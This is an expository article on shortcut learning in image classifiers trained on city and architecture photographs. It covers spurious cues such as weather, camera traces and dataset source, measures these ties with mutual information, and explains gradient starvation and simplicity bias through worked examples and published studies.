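# Shortcut learning in image models trained on city and architecture photographs

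## City photographs as training data, and what counts as a shortcut

Shortcut learning happens when a model solves its training task using a rule that its makers did not intend and that fails under other conditions. *Shortcut Learning in Deep Neural Networks* (Geirhos, Jacobsen and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of a model that seems to classify cows well until they stand somewhere other than on grass, because it has learned to rely on the grass. In city photographs, the sky, the trees, a photographer's watermark and the alphabet on shop signs can all help to predict which city a picture shows, and a model that uses them can score well without recognising any architecture.

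Researchers train models on city and architecture photographs for different purposes. Some models predict where a photograph was taken. *PlaNet* (Weyand, Kostrikov and Philbin, 2016) divides the Earth's surface into 26,263 cells and trains a network on 91 million geotagged photographs to pick the right cell. *The 'Paris-end' of town?* (Nice, Thompson and colleagues, 2019) trains a model to name the city, using 1,000 street-level images from each of 1,074 cities. Other models identify a building's architectural style, architect or year of construction. *Beyond Memorization* (Szu-Tu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) provides 55,546 pictures from 157 countries for dating buildings. Others estimate human judgements, such as how safe or beautiful a street looks. *A machine learning method for the large-scale evaluation of urban visual environment* (Liu, Wang and Wu, 2016) trains a model to reproduce the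 grades, from one to four, that architecture students gave the façades in 2,575 Beijing street views.

Most of these labels take little effort to obtain, which is why the collections can grow so large. A camera writes the coordinates into the file, a search for an architect's name returns pictures of the buildings, and Wikimedia Commons sorts its building pages by year of completion. But each label applies to the whole photograph, including parked cars and clouds, and does not indicate which part of the picture is characteristic of the place.

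### Searching for Paris, patch by patch

Much of the later work builds on a 2012 paper, *What Makes Paris Look like Paris?* In it, Doersch, Singh and colleagues looked for the visual details that give a city its look, using only city names as labels. They downloaded about 10,000 Google Street View images for each of 12 cities. They chose Street View over the photo-sharing site Flickr because Flickr users favour famous landmarks.

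From the Paris images they drew 25,000 small, high-contrast square patches at random. For each patch they found the 20 most similar patches in the entire collection, and they kept the roughly 1,000 candidates whose matches came most often from Paris. This step removes patches of pavement, which have matches everywhere, and patches of the Eiffel Tower, which have hardly any. For each candidate they trained a detector (a linear classifier) to separate its five best Parisian matches from the patches of the other eleven cities. They ran the detector on images it had not yet processed, took the five best new matches and trained again, for three rounds in all. Finally, they ranked the detectors by how many of their 50 strongest responses were in Paris images, and kept the top few hundred.

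The retraining depends on the city labels. In a later version of the article, Doersch, Singh and colleagues (2015) show a patch that contains a street sign and, along its right edge, a vertical bar where the façade ends. A plain similarity measure mostly matched the bar, since vertical bars are common. Because such bars occur in every city while the sign occurs only in Paris, training moved the detector's weight onto the sign.

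The search found doors, balconies, windows with railings, lampposts and street signs, several of which matched illustrations in a standard book on the city's nineteenth-century architecture. The top 100 Paris detectors were tested on unseen images, half from Paris and half from elsewhere. On average, 83% of their strongest responses were in Paris images, compared with 50% by chance. For Prague the figure was 92%.

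The method worked less well on American cities, where it found only a few distinctive elements, some of them car brands and road tunnels. The search favored any pattern that was frequent in one city and rare in the others, and a make of car meets that condition as well as a balcony support does. Doersch and colleagues had assumed that trees, cars and sky would appear in all cities and so cancel out, but this assumption failed for American cars. They also used high-contrast patches, which excluded empty sky, and they noticed the cars because they could inspect every detector's matches by eye. A modern classifier takes in the whole photograph and returns a city name without either safeguard.

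### From pixels to the name of a city

The street-level network of Nice and colleagues is a typical classifier of this kind. It takes in a photograph as 150,528 numbers (224 by 224 pixels with three colour values each), rescaled to lie between −1 and 1. The network consists of layers of simple units. Each unit multiplies its inputs by adjustable weights, adds the results and a constant, and passes the sum through a fixed function. After training, units in the early layers respond to edges and simple shapes, and units in the later layers respond to combinations of these, such as windows and roofs. These responses are the learned features, which nobody specifies in advance.

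The last layer turns the features into one score *s* for every possible label, here every city. A function called softmax converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one:

*p*(city *k*) = exp(*s*ₖ) / Σⱼ exp(*s*ⱼ)

The loss then measures how wrong the output was. The usual choice is cross-entropy, −ln *p*(correct city), which is 0.11 if the model gave the correct city a probability of 90% and 2.30 if it gave it 10%. The training algorithm, stochastic gradient descent, takes a small batch of photographs (64 in this study), calculates how the loss would respond to a small change in each weight, and shifts every weight slightly in the direction that lowers the loss. Nice and colleagues ran through their training images 150 times.

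The model is trained only on photographs and their labels, and no term in the loss refers to buildings. If grey sky helps to lower the loss, each training step strengthens the model's response to grey sky, just as it would strengthen a response to mansard roofs. *Navigating Shortcuts, Spurious Correlations, and Confounders* (Steinmann, Divo and colleagues, 2024) makes the same point about a model that sorts birds into land and water species. That model receives pictures and labels, but no explanation of what makes a bird a waterbird.

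### Passing the test by the wrong rule

Developers usually test a trained model on photographs held back from the same collection it was trained on. This is a *same-source test*. A *new-source test* uses photographs gathered independently, with other cameras, by other people or on other dates.

Geirhos and colleagues classify decision rules by the tests they pass. Most conceivable rules fail on the training images. A rule that fits the training images but fails on held-out images from the same source is overfitted. A shortcut passes both tests but fails on images from elsewhere, where the intended rule still works. To demonstrate this, they trained a small network to tell drawings of stars from drawings of moons. The stars always appeared at the top right or bottom left, and the moons in the other two corners. The network did very well on new drawings of the same kind, but when the experimenters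 moved the shapes to other positions, it did no better than random guessing. Shape, position and the number of white pixels all give the same answers on drawings from the original source, because the moons were smaller as well as in different corners. A convolutional network, the usual type for photographs, could not have learned this particular shortcut.

A study of buildings shows how hard it is to interpret a test score when the training and test photographs come from the same source. For *Deep Learning Architect*, Yoshimura, Cai and colleagues (2018) collected 19,568 photographs of works by 34 architects, most of them Pritzker Prize winners, and added ordinary houses as a thirty-fifth class. Most of the photographs came from web searches, and the researchers took the rest themselves. Their network correctly classified 99.7% of the training photographs and 73.2% of the test photographs,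 while random guessing would get about 3% right. Accuracy ranged from 33% for Rem Koolhaas to 90% for Bernard Tschumi. The researchers conclude that the network captures the characteristics of an architect's design.

That may well be partly true. The 26-point drop in accuracy between training and test is overfitting, and several rules could explain the remaining 73%. The study does not report keeping all photographs of a building in the same set, training or test, so the network may sometimes have recognised a particular building, or its lawn, from training. The kind of photograph may also matter, since accuracy was 73.8% on outdoor pictures from the web and 66.2% on the researchers' own. But both kinds came from one pool, so the comparison does not test the network on a new source, and the researchers' own pictures covered only some of the architects, whose buildings may have been harder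 to classify. A heatmap, which marks the image regions with the most influence on the output, offers some support for the intended rule. For a photograph of Álvaro Siza's school of architecture in Porto, it marked the form of the building, but one photograph is not enough to show that the network used this rule for all 34 architects.

A near-perfect score on held-out images does not rule out a shortcut either. Nice and colleagues also trained a network on satellite images of 1,688 cities, and it named the city correctly for 99.4% of the held-out images. Their sampling formula gives a city of 300,000 people a circle of about 28 square kilometres, but a thousand image tiles of roughly 400 by 400 metres have a combined area of 160 square kilometres. In small cities, almost every held-out tile must therefore show ground that also appears in the training tiles. Overlap does not fully explain the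 score, because a network for street maps, with tiles of the same size and number, reached only 73.2%. When Nice and colleagues applied the satellite network to Melbourne, which they had left out of training, its predictions showed a strong north–south gradient. They suspect this came from traces of how the images had been gathered, such as different acquisition times, which a human viewer would not notice and the held-out test had not revealed.

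### Spurious for which purpose?

The *intended concept* is what the dataset's builders want the model to recognise, for example the architecture of a city. A *cue* is any property of an image that helps predict its label. A cue is *spurious* if it predicts the label in the training photographs but is not part of the intended concept. A *shortcut* is a decision rule that relies on a spurious cue and fails where the cue no longer predicts the label.

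Steinmann and colleagues define spurious correlations formally. Some of a task's input features are relevant to solving it in the intended way, and any correlation between the label and a feature outside that set is spurious, even if it is perfect. The definition includes no test of relevance, so somebody has to choose the relevant features. In their bird example, the water behind a duck is spurious if the model is meant to classify birds by their bodies, but if it is meant to classify them by habitat, the water is relevant and the plumage is spurious.

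Whether a cue in a city photograph is a shortcut depends on what the model is meant to learn. Weyand and colleagues list weather patterns, vegetation, road markings and architectural details as informative cues for locating a picture, and they note that people also use the language of street signs and the side of the road on which cars drive. All of these are fair evidence of location, and a model that ignored palm trees would be worse at the task. For a model meant to recognise architecture, a palm tree is a spurious cue, even if palms reliably grow near the buildings. Doersch and colleagues wanted to capture the look of Paris as a whole, so finding its blue, green and white street signs counted as a success, but relying on the same signs would be a fault in a classifier of building styles.

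The same labels can serve different purposes. Nice and colleagues trained their network on city names, as a geolocation project might, but they wanted to compare urban form, so they processed the street views to suppress details such as the text on road signs. Weather, vegetation and traffic remained. Several of the 19 street views of Melbourne and Sydney that the network labelled as Paris contained white vans, and the researchers warn that the network may respond to how people use a street as much as to its form. With so few images and no comparison set, the influence of the vans is only a suspicion.

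In statistics, a correlation is spurious if it is not causal, regardless of anyone's purpose. Bell and Wang (2024), in *The pragmatic frames of spurious correlations in machine learning*, surveyed the machine-learning literature and found very few papers that use this definition. Researchers instead object to a correlation for one of four reasons: it is irrelevant to the task, it does not generalise to new data, a human would not use it, or it causes social harm. These reasons can conflict. Plane trees along a boulevard generalise to new photographs of the same city, and a human visitor would use them, but they are irrelevant to architecture. A grey sky from one photographer's week in November is also irrelevant, and it does not generalise. On the definitions above, irrelevance alone makes a cue spurious, but a shortcut must also fail when the cue and the label no longer occur together. Relying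 on the plane trees may therefore cause no visible errors until somebody tests the model on a treeless street.

### A thousand photographs of two cities

Suppose someone collects 500 photographs from each of two cities to train a model that tells their architecture apart. Most pictures of city A happen to have been taken on cloudy days, and most pictures of city B on clear ones. Photographs with the same label and the same value of a cue form a *group*. Here the label is the city and the cue is the weather, so there are four groups.

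| Group | Photographs | Correct under the rule "cloudy means A, clear means B" |
|---|---|---|
| City A, cloudy | 450 | 450 |
| City A, clear | 50 | 0 |
| City B, cloudy | 50 | 0 |
| City B, clear | 450 | 450 |
| All | 1,000 | 900 |

The rule scores 90% without using any building pixels. It also lowers the loss. A model that gives city A a probability of 0.9 under cloud and 0.1 under a clear sky has an average cross-entropy of 0.33, compared with 0.69 for a model that always gives each city a probability of 0.5.

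Suppose the developer holds back 200 of the photographs in the same proportions. The cloud rule gets 180 of them right. A rival model that uses only façades, and is right for 85% of the photographs in every group, scores lower, with 170. On new photographs with as many cloudy as clear days in each city, the cloud rule's accuracy drops to 50%, while the rival's stays at 85%. The cloud rule would also have scored 50% on a collection with 250 photographs in each group. Reporting accuracy for the worst group, here zero, reveals that the cloud rule fails completely on some photographs, which the overall score does not show; it is always wrong in two of the groups.

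A real network can combine sky and façade, but in this collection that would not help much. Suppose the façade cue indicates only A or B, with no degree of confidence, and is right 85% of the time in any weather. For a cloudy photograph whose façade indicates city B, the training proportions give odds of 0.9 × 0.15 to 0.1 × 0.85, or about a 61% chance of city A. The most accurate way to use both cues on these thousand photographs is therefore to follow the sky whenever they disagree.

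## How a photo collection ties weather, camera and source to the label

In the example of the two cities, 90% of the photographs of city A were cloudy and 90% of those of city B were clear. Ordinary ways of gathering pictures can produce such an imbalance unintentionally. Steinmann and colleagues distinguish spurious correlations that already exist in the world from those that arise in sampling. Glasgow has more cloudy days than Athens, so even a random sample of photographs would link cloud with Glasgow. If all the pictures of Glasgow come from one wet week, sampling makes the link much stronger than the climate alone would.

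### From the street to the training folder

A team that needs photographs of two cities may well use whatever is available, such as a street-level survey by car for city A and a student's phone pictures for city B. Every difference between the survey and the phone pictures is then also a difference between the cities in the data. Geirhos and colleagues describe a medical case with the same structure. A network that detected pneumonia in X-ray scans from several hospitals did surprisingly badly on scans from new ones. It had learned to identify the hospital almost perfectly, for example from a metal token on the scan. Because pneumonia was more common at some hospitals than at others, the hospital alone allowed a fairly good prediction. With one camera per city, the camera alone would be enough to identify the city every time.

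Cameras leave traces in their pictures. In *Processing and acquisition traces in visual encoders*, Ramos, Stojnić and colleagues (2025) examined 47 image encoders, which are networks that turn a picture into a list of numbers for other programs to use. They collected 356,459 Flickr photographs along with the camera data stored in the files. They masked the central 95% of each picture, so that the subject could not reveal the camera, and trained a linear classifier to identify the manufacturer from the encoder's output. There were nine manufacturers, so random guessing would be right about 11% of the time. The classifier was right more than 20% of the time with every vision-language model (an encoder trained on images together with text), and more than 30% of the time with some. These figures are low, but the classifier had information from only a thin border of pixels, and no photographer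 had pictures in both the training and test sets.

The date of a visit matters as much as the equipment. If a team visits city A in November and city B in June, its photographs of A show bare trees and low sun, while those of B show full leaves and short shadows. If each visit lasts one day, all 500 photographs of a city share the same sky, and perhaps the same scaffolding or street market. *A Deeper Look at Dataset Bias* (2015) uses the term capture bias for the effects of how people take pictures, including their choice of device, viewpoint and lighting.

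Photographs in the same collection tend to share similar viewpoints. Torralba and Efros (2011), in *Unbiased Look at Dataset Bias*, found this in pictures of everyday objects. The object was nearly always in the middle, one collection showed cars mostly from the side, and in a Google image search for "mug" almost all the handles pointed right. City collections can differ in the same way. If a survey car photographs city A, it records façades at an angle from the middle of the road. If people on foot photograph city B, they stand opposite buildings and tilt their phones upwards. Vertical lines that converge towards the top of the picture would then predict city B.

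Images collected from the web reflect the habits of the people who took and posted them, rather than the team's. Torralba and Efros point out that a keyword search returns only particular types of images. The type can also differ from place to place. A search for Venice may return postcard views in evening light, while a search for a small industrial town may return mostly residents' snapshots and estate agents' listings. The label is then correlated with the lens, the time of day and the amount of editing. *Field Studies with Multimedia Big Data* (2017) notes that YFCC100M, a collection of 100 million Flickr images, leans towards the United States and that some users supply a much larger share of it than others. If a city has few pictures, one such user could have supplied most of them, and that person's camera, favourite season and watermark would all help to predict the city. Ramos and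 colleagues limited each user to ten pictures a month to keep a few prolific photographers from dominating their data.

The downloaded files also differ in ways unrelated to the scene. JPEG compression saves space by discarding fine detail, and websites use different settings. The team also has to resize all pictures to the same dimensions, often 224 by 224 pixels. Shrinking a photograph 3,000 pixels wide blends many pixels into one, while enlarging a thumbnail 100 pixels wide adds pixels that weren't in the original and leaves the image softer. In another test, Ramos and colleagues gave ordinary photographs one of six levels of compression. With the best vision-language models, a linear classifier identified the level correctly more than 80% of the time, compared with 17% by chance.

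Sometimes the label itself depends on the source. Torralba and Efros mention that one person calls "lawn" what another calls "grass". If one archive files a building under Beaux-Arts and another would file it under Neoclassical, a model trained on both can reproduce their labels only by recognising which archive a photo came from.

### Measuring the tie in bits

Mutual information puts all these ties on one scale. It gives the number of bits of uncertainty about the label that disappear once the cue is known:

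*I*(cue; label) = *H*(label) − *H*(label | cue)

*H* stands for entropy, the measure of uncertainty. For two possibilities with probabilities *p* and 1 − *p*, it is

*H*(*p*) = −*p* log₂ *p* − (1 − *p*) log₂(1 − *p*)

In the running example, half the photographs show each city, so the uncertainty about the city is *H*(0.5) = 1 bit before the weather is known. City A appears in 90% of cloudy photographs, which leaves *H*(0.1) = 0.47 bits of uncertainty, and a clear photograph leaves the same amount. Knowing the weather therefore removes 1 − *H*(0.1) = 0.53 bits. The façade cue, which was right for 85% of the photographs, removes 1 − *H*(0.15) = 0.39 bits.

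Using the weather lowered the average training loss (cross-entropy) by 0.368. The loss uses natural logarithms, so dividing by ln 2 converts this reduction to bits and gives 0.53 again. Mutual information is the largest reduction in average loss that a model can get from the cue alone. It drops quickly as the groups become more even, to 0.28 bits with an 80:20 split in each city and only 0.03 bits with a 60:40 split.

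*Data AUDIT* (2023), a method for finding likely shortcuts in a dataset, uses mutual information to measure an attribute's *utility*. It adds *detectability* as a second condition, because a model can exploit only what shows in the image. If a team photographed city A on a Tuesday and city B on a Saturday, the weekday would have a utility of one bit, but a network could use it only through visible signs such as closed shops or a weekend market.

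The method measures detectability by predicting the attribute from the image and calculating the mutual information between the prediction and the true value within each label. It does this within each label because someone who recognised city A by its façades and always answered "cloudy" would be right 90% of the time without looking at the sky. That answer never changes within city A, so it shares no information with the weather there. By comparison, a cloud detector that is right for 95% of the photographs would share 0.30 bits with the weather within each city, out of a possible 0.47.

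An attribute that scores high on both measures is not necessarily spurious. *Detecting Dataset Bias in Medical AI* (2025), which uses the same two measures, notes that features with a causal role in the task can also score high. For example, the shape of the roofs might well score higher than the clouds.

### Name That Dataset

Torralba and Efros tested how recognisable a photograph's source is with a game they called Name That Dataset. They took 1,000 random training images from each of twelve well-known collections and trained a linear classifier to name the collection from a simple summary of the picture, such as a 32 by 32 pixel thumbnail or a count of edge directions. On 300 test images from each collection, the best version was right 39% of the time, compared with 8% by chance. That is not very surprising, because the collections had different purposes, and some had more city scenes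 while others had more countryside. So they repeated the test using only cut-out pictures of cars from five of the collections. The classifier still named the right collection for 61% of the cars, compared with 20% by chance.

Liu and He (2024), in *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, repeated the test of guessing which collection an image came from, using far larger collections built to cover as much of the visual world as possible. Their main experiment used YFCC, CC (12 million web images with captions) and DataComp (a billion images from Common Crawl, which crawls the web). They trained a convolutional network on a million images from each collection and tested it on 10,000 held-out images from each. The network identified the right collection for 84.7% of the test images, compared with 33.3% by chance. By Fano's inequality, which turns an error rate into a lower limit on mutual information,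 a picture must carry at least 0.8 of the 1.58 bits needed to identify one source out of three. A tiny network with 7,000 weights still reached 72.4%. Twenty volunteers, all machine-learning researchers, averaged 45.4%, although they could browse the labelled training images for as long as they liked.

Memorising training images cannot explain a score on held-out images. Liu and He also ran a control in which they trained a network to tell apart three random samples drawn from YFCC alone. The network did no better than chance on new images, even when it had memorised every training image.

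Of the 20 ways to choose three collections out of six, 16 gave an accuracy above 80%. The other four gave between 62.8% and 72.1%, and they are the only ones that include both DataComp and LAION, two collections drawn from Common Crawl. Sharing a source evidently makes collections harder to tell apart.

### Different subjects or different file sizes?

A curator can notice too many postcard views of one city but not which pictures a computer has enlarged, so it matters which kind of difference the networks in these experiments were responding to. Liu and He added noise, blurred the images or changed their colours to try to remove technical traces, and accuracy stayed between 75% and 81%. They concluded that such traces were not the main cause of the networks' accuracy.

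In *Understanding Bias in Large-Scale Visual Datasets*, Zeng, Yin and Liu (2024) reduced the same three collections to one kind of information at a time and trained a new model on each version.

| What the model received | Collection named correctly |
|---|---|
| Original photographs | 82.0% |
| Outlines of objects | 73.2% |
| Estimated distance of each point from the camera | 73.1% |
| Map of object types (wall, building, sky and so on) | 69.8% |
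| One-sentence description in words | 63.8% |
| One flat colour, the average of the whole picture | 48.5% |
| Chance | 33.3% |

A written sentence contains no compression or resizing traces, so the 63.8% must come largely from what the pictures show. The distance maps show that scene layout also differs between sources, as one would expect if photographers stand in different places. The flat colours worked mainly because YFCC photographs are much darker than the others, which suggests that overall brightness alone could help reveal the source of a city photograph.

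Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that the original size of the images explains most of the accuracy. The three collections have different typical sizes, and resizing leaves different traces on large and small pictures. They trained three networks on 10,000 images per collection, and the networks reached 84% to 87% accuracy. They then tested the networks on computer-generated textures that depicted nothing. The networks assigned textures of 100 by 100 pixels, a common size in DataComp, to DataComp 75% to 83% of the time. They assigned textures of 640 by 640 pixels, typical of CC, to CC about half the time. When the researchers shrank all photographs to 112 by 112 pixels before enlarging them to 224, accuracy fell to between 68% and 72%.

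The textures are good evidence that the networks use image size. The shrinking test is harder to interpret, because it removes real detail as well as resizing traces. Liu and He had shrunk their images further, to 64 by 64 pixels, and still got 78.4% accuracy, though with a hundred times as many training images. The clearest result comes from another of Saleknia and Sabokrou's tests, in which a network had to tell DataComp pictures from copies enlarged by a different network. It was right 95% of the time, compared with 50% by chance, even though the subjects were identical.

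To estimate how much the subjects differ, Saleknia and Sabokrou sorted the images into three clusters by visual similarity, without using the collection names. When they matched the clusters to the collections as well as possible, only 47% of the images were assigned to the right collection, and they conclude that the difference in content is small. But clustering picks up the largest differences between pictures, such as people versus landscapes, and could miss a smaller difference that is consistent between collections. The 63.8% from written descriptions also suggests a larger difference in content than the 47% does. Subject matter and image size both reveal the source, but the experiments so far do not show how much each contributes.

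### When a recognisable source affects the task

In all these games the source is the label, so the network has nothing else to learn. The results show that a network can easily detect the source, but how much this helps with another task depends on how that task's collection was put together. If all the pictures of city A came from YFCC and all those of city B from DataComp, identifying the source would also identify the city, and the source would carry one full bit of information about the city. If each city drew half its pictures from each collection, the network could recognise the source just as well, but this would not help it identify the city. The games also do not show how a network would behave on buildings, because Liu and He deliberately left out collections devoted to a single kind of scene, such as cities.

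Ramos and colleagues did measure an effect on another task, the recognition of ordinary objects and species. They labelled each test image according to the most similar training images, with similarity based on an encoder's output. In one version, the training images of the correct class had the same compression as the test image and all others had a different one. In another, they reversed this. For some encoders, accuracy changed considerably between the two, most of all for vision-language models. When they assigned compression levels at random across all classes, so that compression had no connection with the label, accuracy was usually only slightly below that of a test with uniform compression.

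Cameras had a similar effect. The researchers photographed 730 objects and scenes twice from the same angle, once with a modern smartphone and once with an older digital camera. They used one picture of each pair to search for the other. An encoder could find the match almost every time when the wrong answers came from the other type of camera, but less than 85% of the time when the wrong answers came from the same type as the search picture. In those failed searches, the encoder treated pictures of different things from similar cameras as more alike than two pictures of the same thing.

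Moving a model to another collection can be much more damaging. Torralba and Efros trained car classifiers on six collections, and their mean average precision fell from 53.4% on the collection each was trained on to 27.5% on the others. Source cues may explain part of this drop, but so may different definitions of a car. The difficulty of the test images also matters. A person classifier trained on ImageNet scored 20.7% on ImageNet but 33.9% on the other collections, because two of them were easy.

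### More photographs from the same source

A larger sample reduces accidental ties. If the weather is unrelated to the city and each photograph is drawn independently, chance alone produces an average mutual information between weather and city of about 1/(2*N* ln 2) bits in a sample of *N* photographs. This is 0.036 bits for 20 photographs and 0.0007 bits for 1,000.

Photographs from the same day are not independent samples of the weather. Suppose both cities have cloud on half of all days, and the team spends one day in each. There is a 50% chance that one day is cloudy and the other clear, and if so, the weather identifies the city perfectly, whether the team takes 50 pictures or 50,000. The sample size *N* for weather is therefore the number of days, not photographs. With 50 days in each city, the accidental part of the information falls to about 0.007 bits. More days would not remove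 a real difference in climate. If city A were cloudy on 70% of days and city B on 40%, the weather would still provide 0.07 bits.

Adding photographs does not weaken a cue if the source keeps supplying them in the same proportions. If an archive supplies nine cloudy pictures of city A for every clear one, and the reverse for city B, the mutual information between weather and city stays at 0.53 bits for a thousand photographs or a million. The larger collection only gives the network more examples from which to learn the cue. More training photographs also made it easier for networks to recognise which collection a picture came from. In Torralba and Efros's version of this task, accuracy was still rising at the largest training size. Liu and He got 72.4% with 10,000 images per collection, 80.1% with 100,000 and 84.7% with a million. They think this suggests that the network learns general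 patterns in what the pictures show, while Saleknia and Sabokrou think it learns the distribution of image sizes more precisely.

Training pictures from a new source don't fully replace pictures from the old one if the test still uses the old source. Torralba and Efros calculated that, for a detector tested on the PASCAL collection, a car picture from the LabelMe collection was worth only 0.26 of a PASCAL picture. They estimated that modestly improving a detector trained on 1,250 PASCAL examples would take 50,000 LabelMe examples. Mixing sources helps more when the test also covers several sources. Liu and He trained a network on each of six collections and another on an equal mixture of all six, with the same total number of images. The network trained on a given collection did best on that collection, but the one trained on the mixture had the lowest average loss across all six.

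## Why training settles on the easier cue

Mutual information limits how much a cue can help a network, but it does not determine which of two equally informative cues the network will use. Suppose every photograph of city A shows a cloudy sky and one kind of façade, and every photograph of city B shows a clear sky and another kind. Each cue then carries one full bit of information about the city, and a network could bring the training loss close to zero with either. Because both cues fit the training photographs equally well, which one the network uses depends on how it learns.

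### A model with two weights

A model with one weight per cue is enough to show the effect. Let *s* be +1 for a cloudy sky and −1 for a clear one, and let *f* be +1 for a façade typical of city A and −1 for one typical of city B. The model adds the two cues into a score:

*z* = w_s · *a* · *s* + w_f · *b* · *f*

The weights w_s and w_f start at zero and change during training. The fixed strengths *a* and *b* describe how prominent each cue is in the picture. Here *a* = 1 and *b* = 0.1, because a sky can fill a third of a photograph while two façade styles may differ only in their window frames. The probability of city A is σ(*z*) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*z*)), which is the softmax formula for two cities.

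For a photograph of city A, the cross-entropy loss is −ln σ(*z*), and one step of gradient descent with step size *η* changes the weights by

Δw_s = *η* · *a* · σ(−*z*)

Δw_f = *η* · *b* · σ(−*z*)

A photograph of city B produces the same changes, because its cues and its label both have the opposite sign. The sky weight therefore always grows ten times as fast as the façade weight. Computing the score multiplies each weight by its cue's strength again, so the sky contributes *a*²/*b*² = 100 times as much to the score as the façade.

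When *z* reaches 3, the model gives the correct city a probability of 95%. The sky contributes 2.97 to that score and the façade 0.03. If a photograph shows city A on a clear day, the sky's contribution changes sign and the score becomes −2.97 + 0.03 = −2.94, so the model predicts city B with 95% confidence.

More training barely helps, because both updates contain the factor σ(−*z*), the probability the model assigns to the wrong city. This factor is 0.5 at the start and about 0.05 at *z* = 3. By then the façade weight is growing at a tenth of its original speed, although the model has learned almost nothing about façades. The table compares this model with one trained without the sky cue, at a step size of 0.1.

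| Training steps | Total score with both cues | Façade's part with both cues | Façade's part without the sky |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 | 3.0 | 0.03 | 0.11 |
| 2,200 | 5.4 | 0.05 | 0.85 |

After 2,200 steps, a model trained on the façade alone would assign 70% probability to the correct answer and still be improving. In the model trained on both cues, learning from the sky has by then removed nearly all the error that the façade weight could have learned from.

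This effect is called gradient starvation, a term from *On the Learning Dynamics of Deep Neural Networks* (2018). *Gradient Starvation* (2020) defines one feature as starving another if making the first stronger leaves the fully trained network less responsive to the second. The paper proves that this happens for two coupled features of unequal strength in a simplified, linearised network trained with cross-entropy. It also gives an example with a real network of 500 hidden units, trained on points in a plane. When a straight line could not separate the two classes, the network used both the horizontal and the vertical position. Shifting the points slightly opened a narrow gap between the classes, and the network then used only the horizontal position. Longer training, weight decay, dropout and a different optimiser all failed to make it use the vertical position again.

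Starvation does no harm if the dominant cue also predicts the label in new photographs. *Gradient Starvation* points out that it can even prevent overfitting, because the network never learns the weaker features, some of which may be noise.

### When the sky is wrong one time in ten

Real collections usually contain exceptions. Suppose the sky agrees with the city in 90% of the photographs, as in the earlier collection of a thousand, but the façade is now always right. The sky weight grows until the sky contributes ln 9, or about 2.2, to the score, which corresponds to 90% confidence. An ordinary photograph then has an error of 0.1 and an exception an error of 0.9. Exceptions are one-ninth as common but have nine times the error, so the two groups affect the weights by equal amounts. Their effects on the sky weight are in opposite directions and cancel out, but both groups increase the façade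 weight.

The model therefore learns about façades from the exceptions, though slowly. With the same step size of 0.1, the façade's contribution overtakes the sky's after about 10,000 steps, when both are about 1.4. From then on, the model also classifies the exceptions correctly. If the sky had always matched the label, the façade would have contributed only 0.07 by then.

A large network can also deal with exceptions to the easier cue by memorising them. Every photograph has details that no other picture shares, such as a particular crane or the sensor noise. In *The Pitfalls of Memorization*, Bayat, Pezeshki and colleagues (2024) simulated training with and without such details, using a spurious feature that was right 90% of the time and a weaker core feature that was always right. Without the unique details, the model relied on the spurious feature at first and later switched to the core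 one. When the details were present, the model used them to fit the exceptions, and the training loss fell to zero before it had learned the core feature.

In the two-weight model, memorising is faster when an exception's private details are strong enough. In a collection of 1,000 photographs, each picture accounts for a thousandth of the average loss. If the details have a combined strength of about 1.4, their contribution to the exception's score grows as fast as the façade's. If they are stronger, their contribution grows faster and outweighs the façade's. With 10,000 photographs they would need a strength of about 4.5, because each picture counts for less. But each photograph contains 150,528 numbers, so it can hold many private details.

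Bayat and colleagues also proved a result for linear models trained on very many examples with almost no weight decay. When the examples have no private details, such a model classifies all the training examples correctly and is also right on new ones. When there are enough private details and the spurious feature is strong enough, the model still classifies every training example correctly but follows the spurious feature on every new one. A perfect training score therefore can't show whether a model will follow the spurious feature on new examples.

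Networks trained on pictures fall between these extremes. Waterbirds is a widely used dataset made by pasting photographs of land birds and water birds onto land or water backgrounds. In the training pictures, bird and background match 95% of the time. Bayat and colleagues found that an ordinary network reached 97.3% accuracy on average but only 72.6% on the combination of bird and background it handled worst. They also estimated how much the network's confidence in each training picture depended on having trained on that picture. It depended more for birds on the "wrong" background, as one would expect if the network had memorised them. *Uncovering Memorization Effect in the Presence of Spurious Correlations* (2025) traces this memorisation to certain parts of a network. Disturbing those parts greatly reduced accuracy on the exceptions but hardly affected the other examples.

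A larger collection can make the exceptions to an easy cue matter more, even if their share stays the same. *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias* (Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues, 2026) treats learning as a way of writing down the training labels as briefly as possible. The total length is the length of the rule plus the length of the information needed to correct its mistakes. A sky rule that is right 90% of the time needs 0.47 bits of correction per photograph, while a perfect façade rule needs none. If the façade rule takes 10,000 bits more to describe, its total becomes shorter at about 21,000 photographs. If the sky rule is always right, its total stays shorter however many photographs are added.

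In experiments on partly artificial data, Marty and colleagues found that neural networks moved from one feature to another in the order this theory predicts. The theory also implies that a smaller dataset sometimes produces a more robust model, because with enough data a network can learn complicated cues that are just as unreliable as the simple ones.

### Texture, simplicity and frequency

Researchers noticed these preferences in image networks before they had a common explanation for them. Experiments from 2018 onwards found that convolutional networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled web photographs, recognised objects mainly by texture, whereas people rely on shape. *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning* (Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues, 2023) gives the example of a hairless cat, whose wrinkled skin a network could mistake for an elephant's. It also describes a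 2022 experiment with pictures that combined one object's shape with another's texture. The texture covered the background too, and as the experimenters faded the background texture, the networks relied more on shape. So the preference for texture depended partly on how much of it the picture contained.

Texture is sometimes a valid cue in architecture. Brickwork may help define a style, but a network that relies on it could confuse a brick Gothic church with a brick warehouse.

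*The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks* (Shah, Tamuly and colleagues, 2020) tested how strongly networks prefer simple cues. The researchers measured a cue's complexity by the number of straight pieces in the boundary that separates the classes. A simple cue needs one cut, with all positive examples on one side. A complex cue needs several, because the classes alternate in bands. In one data set, either kind of cue was enough to classify every example. The researchers shuffled the values of one kind of cue between examples to test whether a trained network had used it. Shuffling the simple cue reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the complex ones left it unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained on the same number of examples without the simple cue learned the complex ones perfectly.

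In one image experiment, each picture had a handwritten digit above a small photograph, with zeros always above cars and ones above trucks. Four standard convolutional networks trained on 50,000 such pictures classified all the test pictures correctly by the digit alone. Replacing the cars with trucks did not change their output. One of the networks could tell cars from trucks with 95.4% accuracy when trained on the photographs alone.

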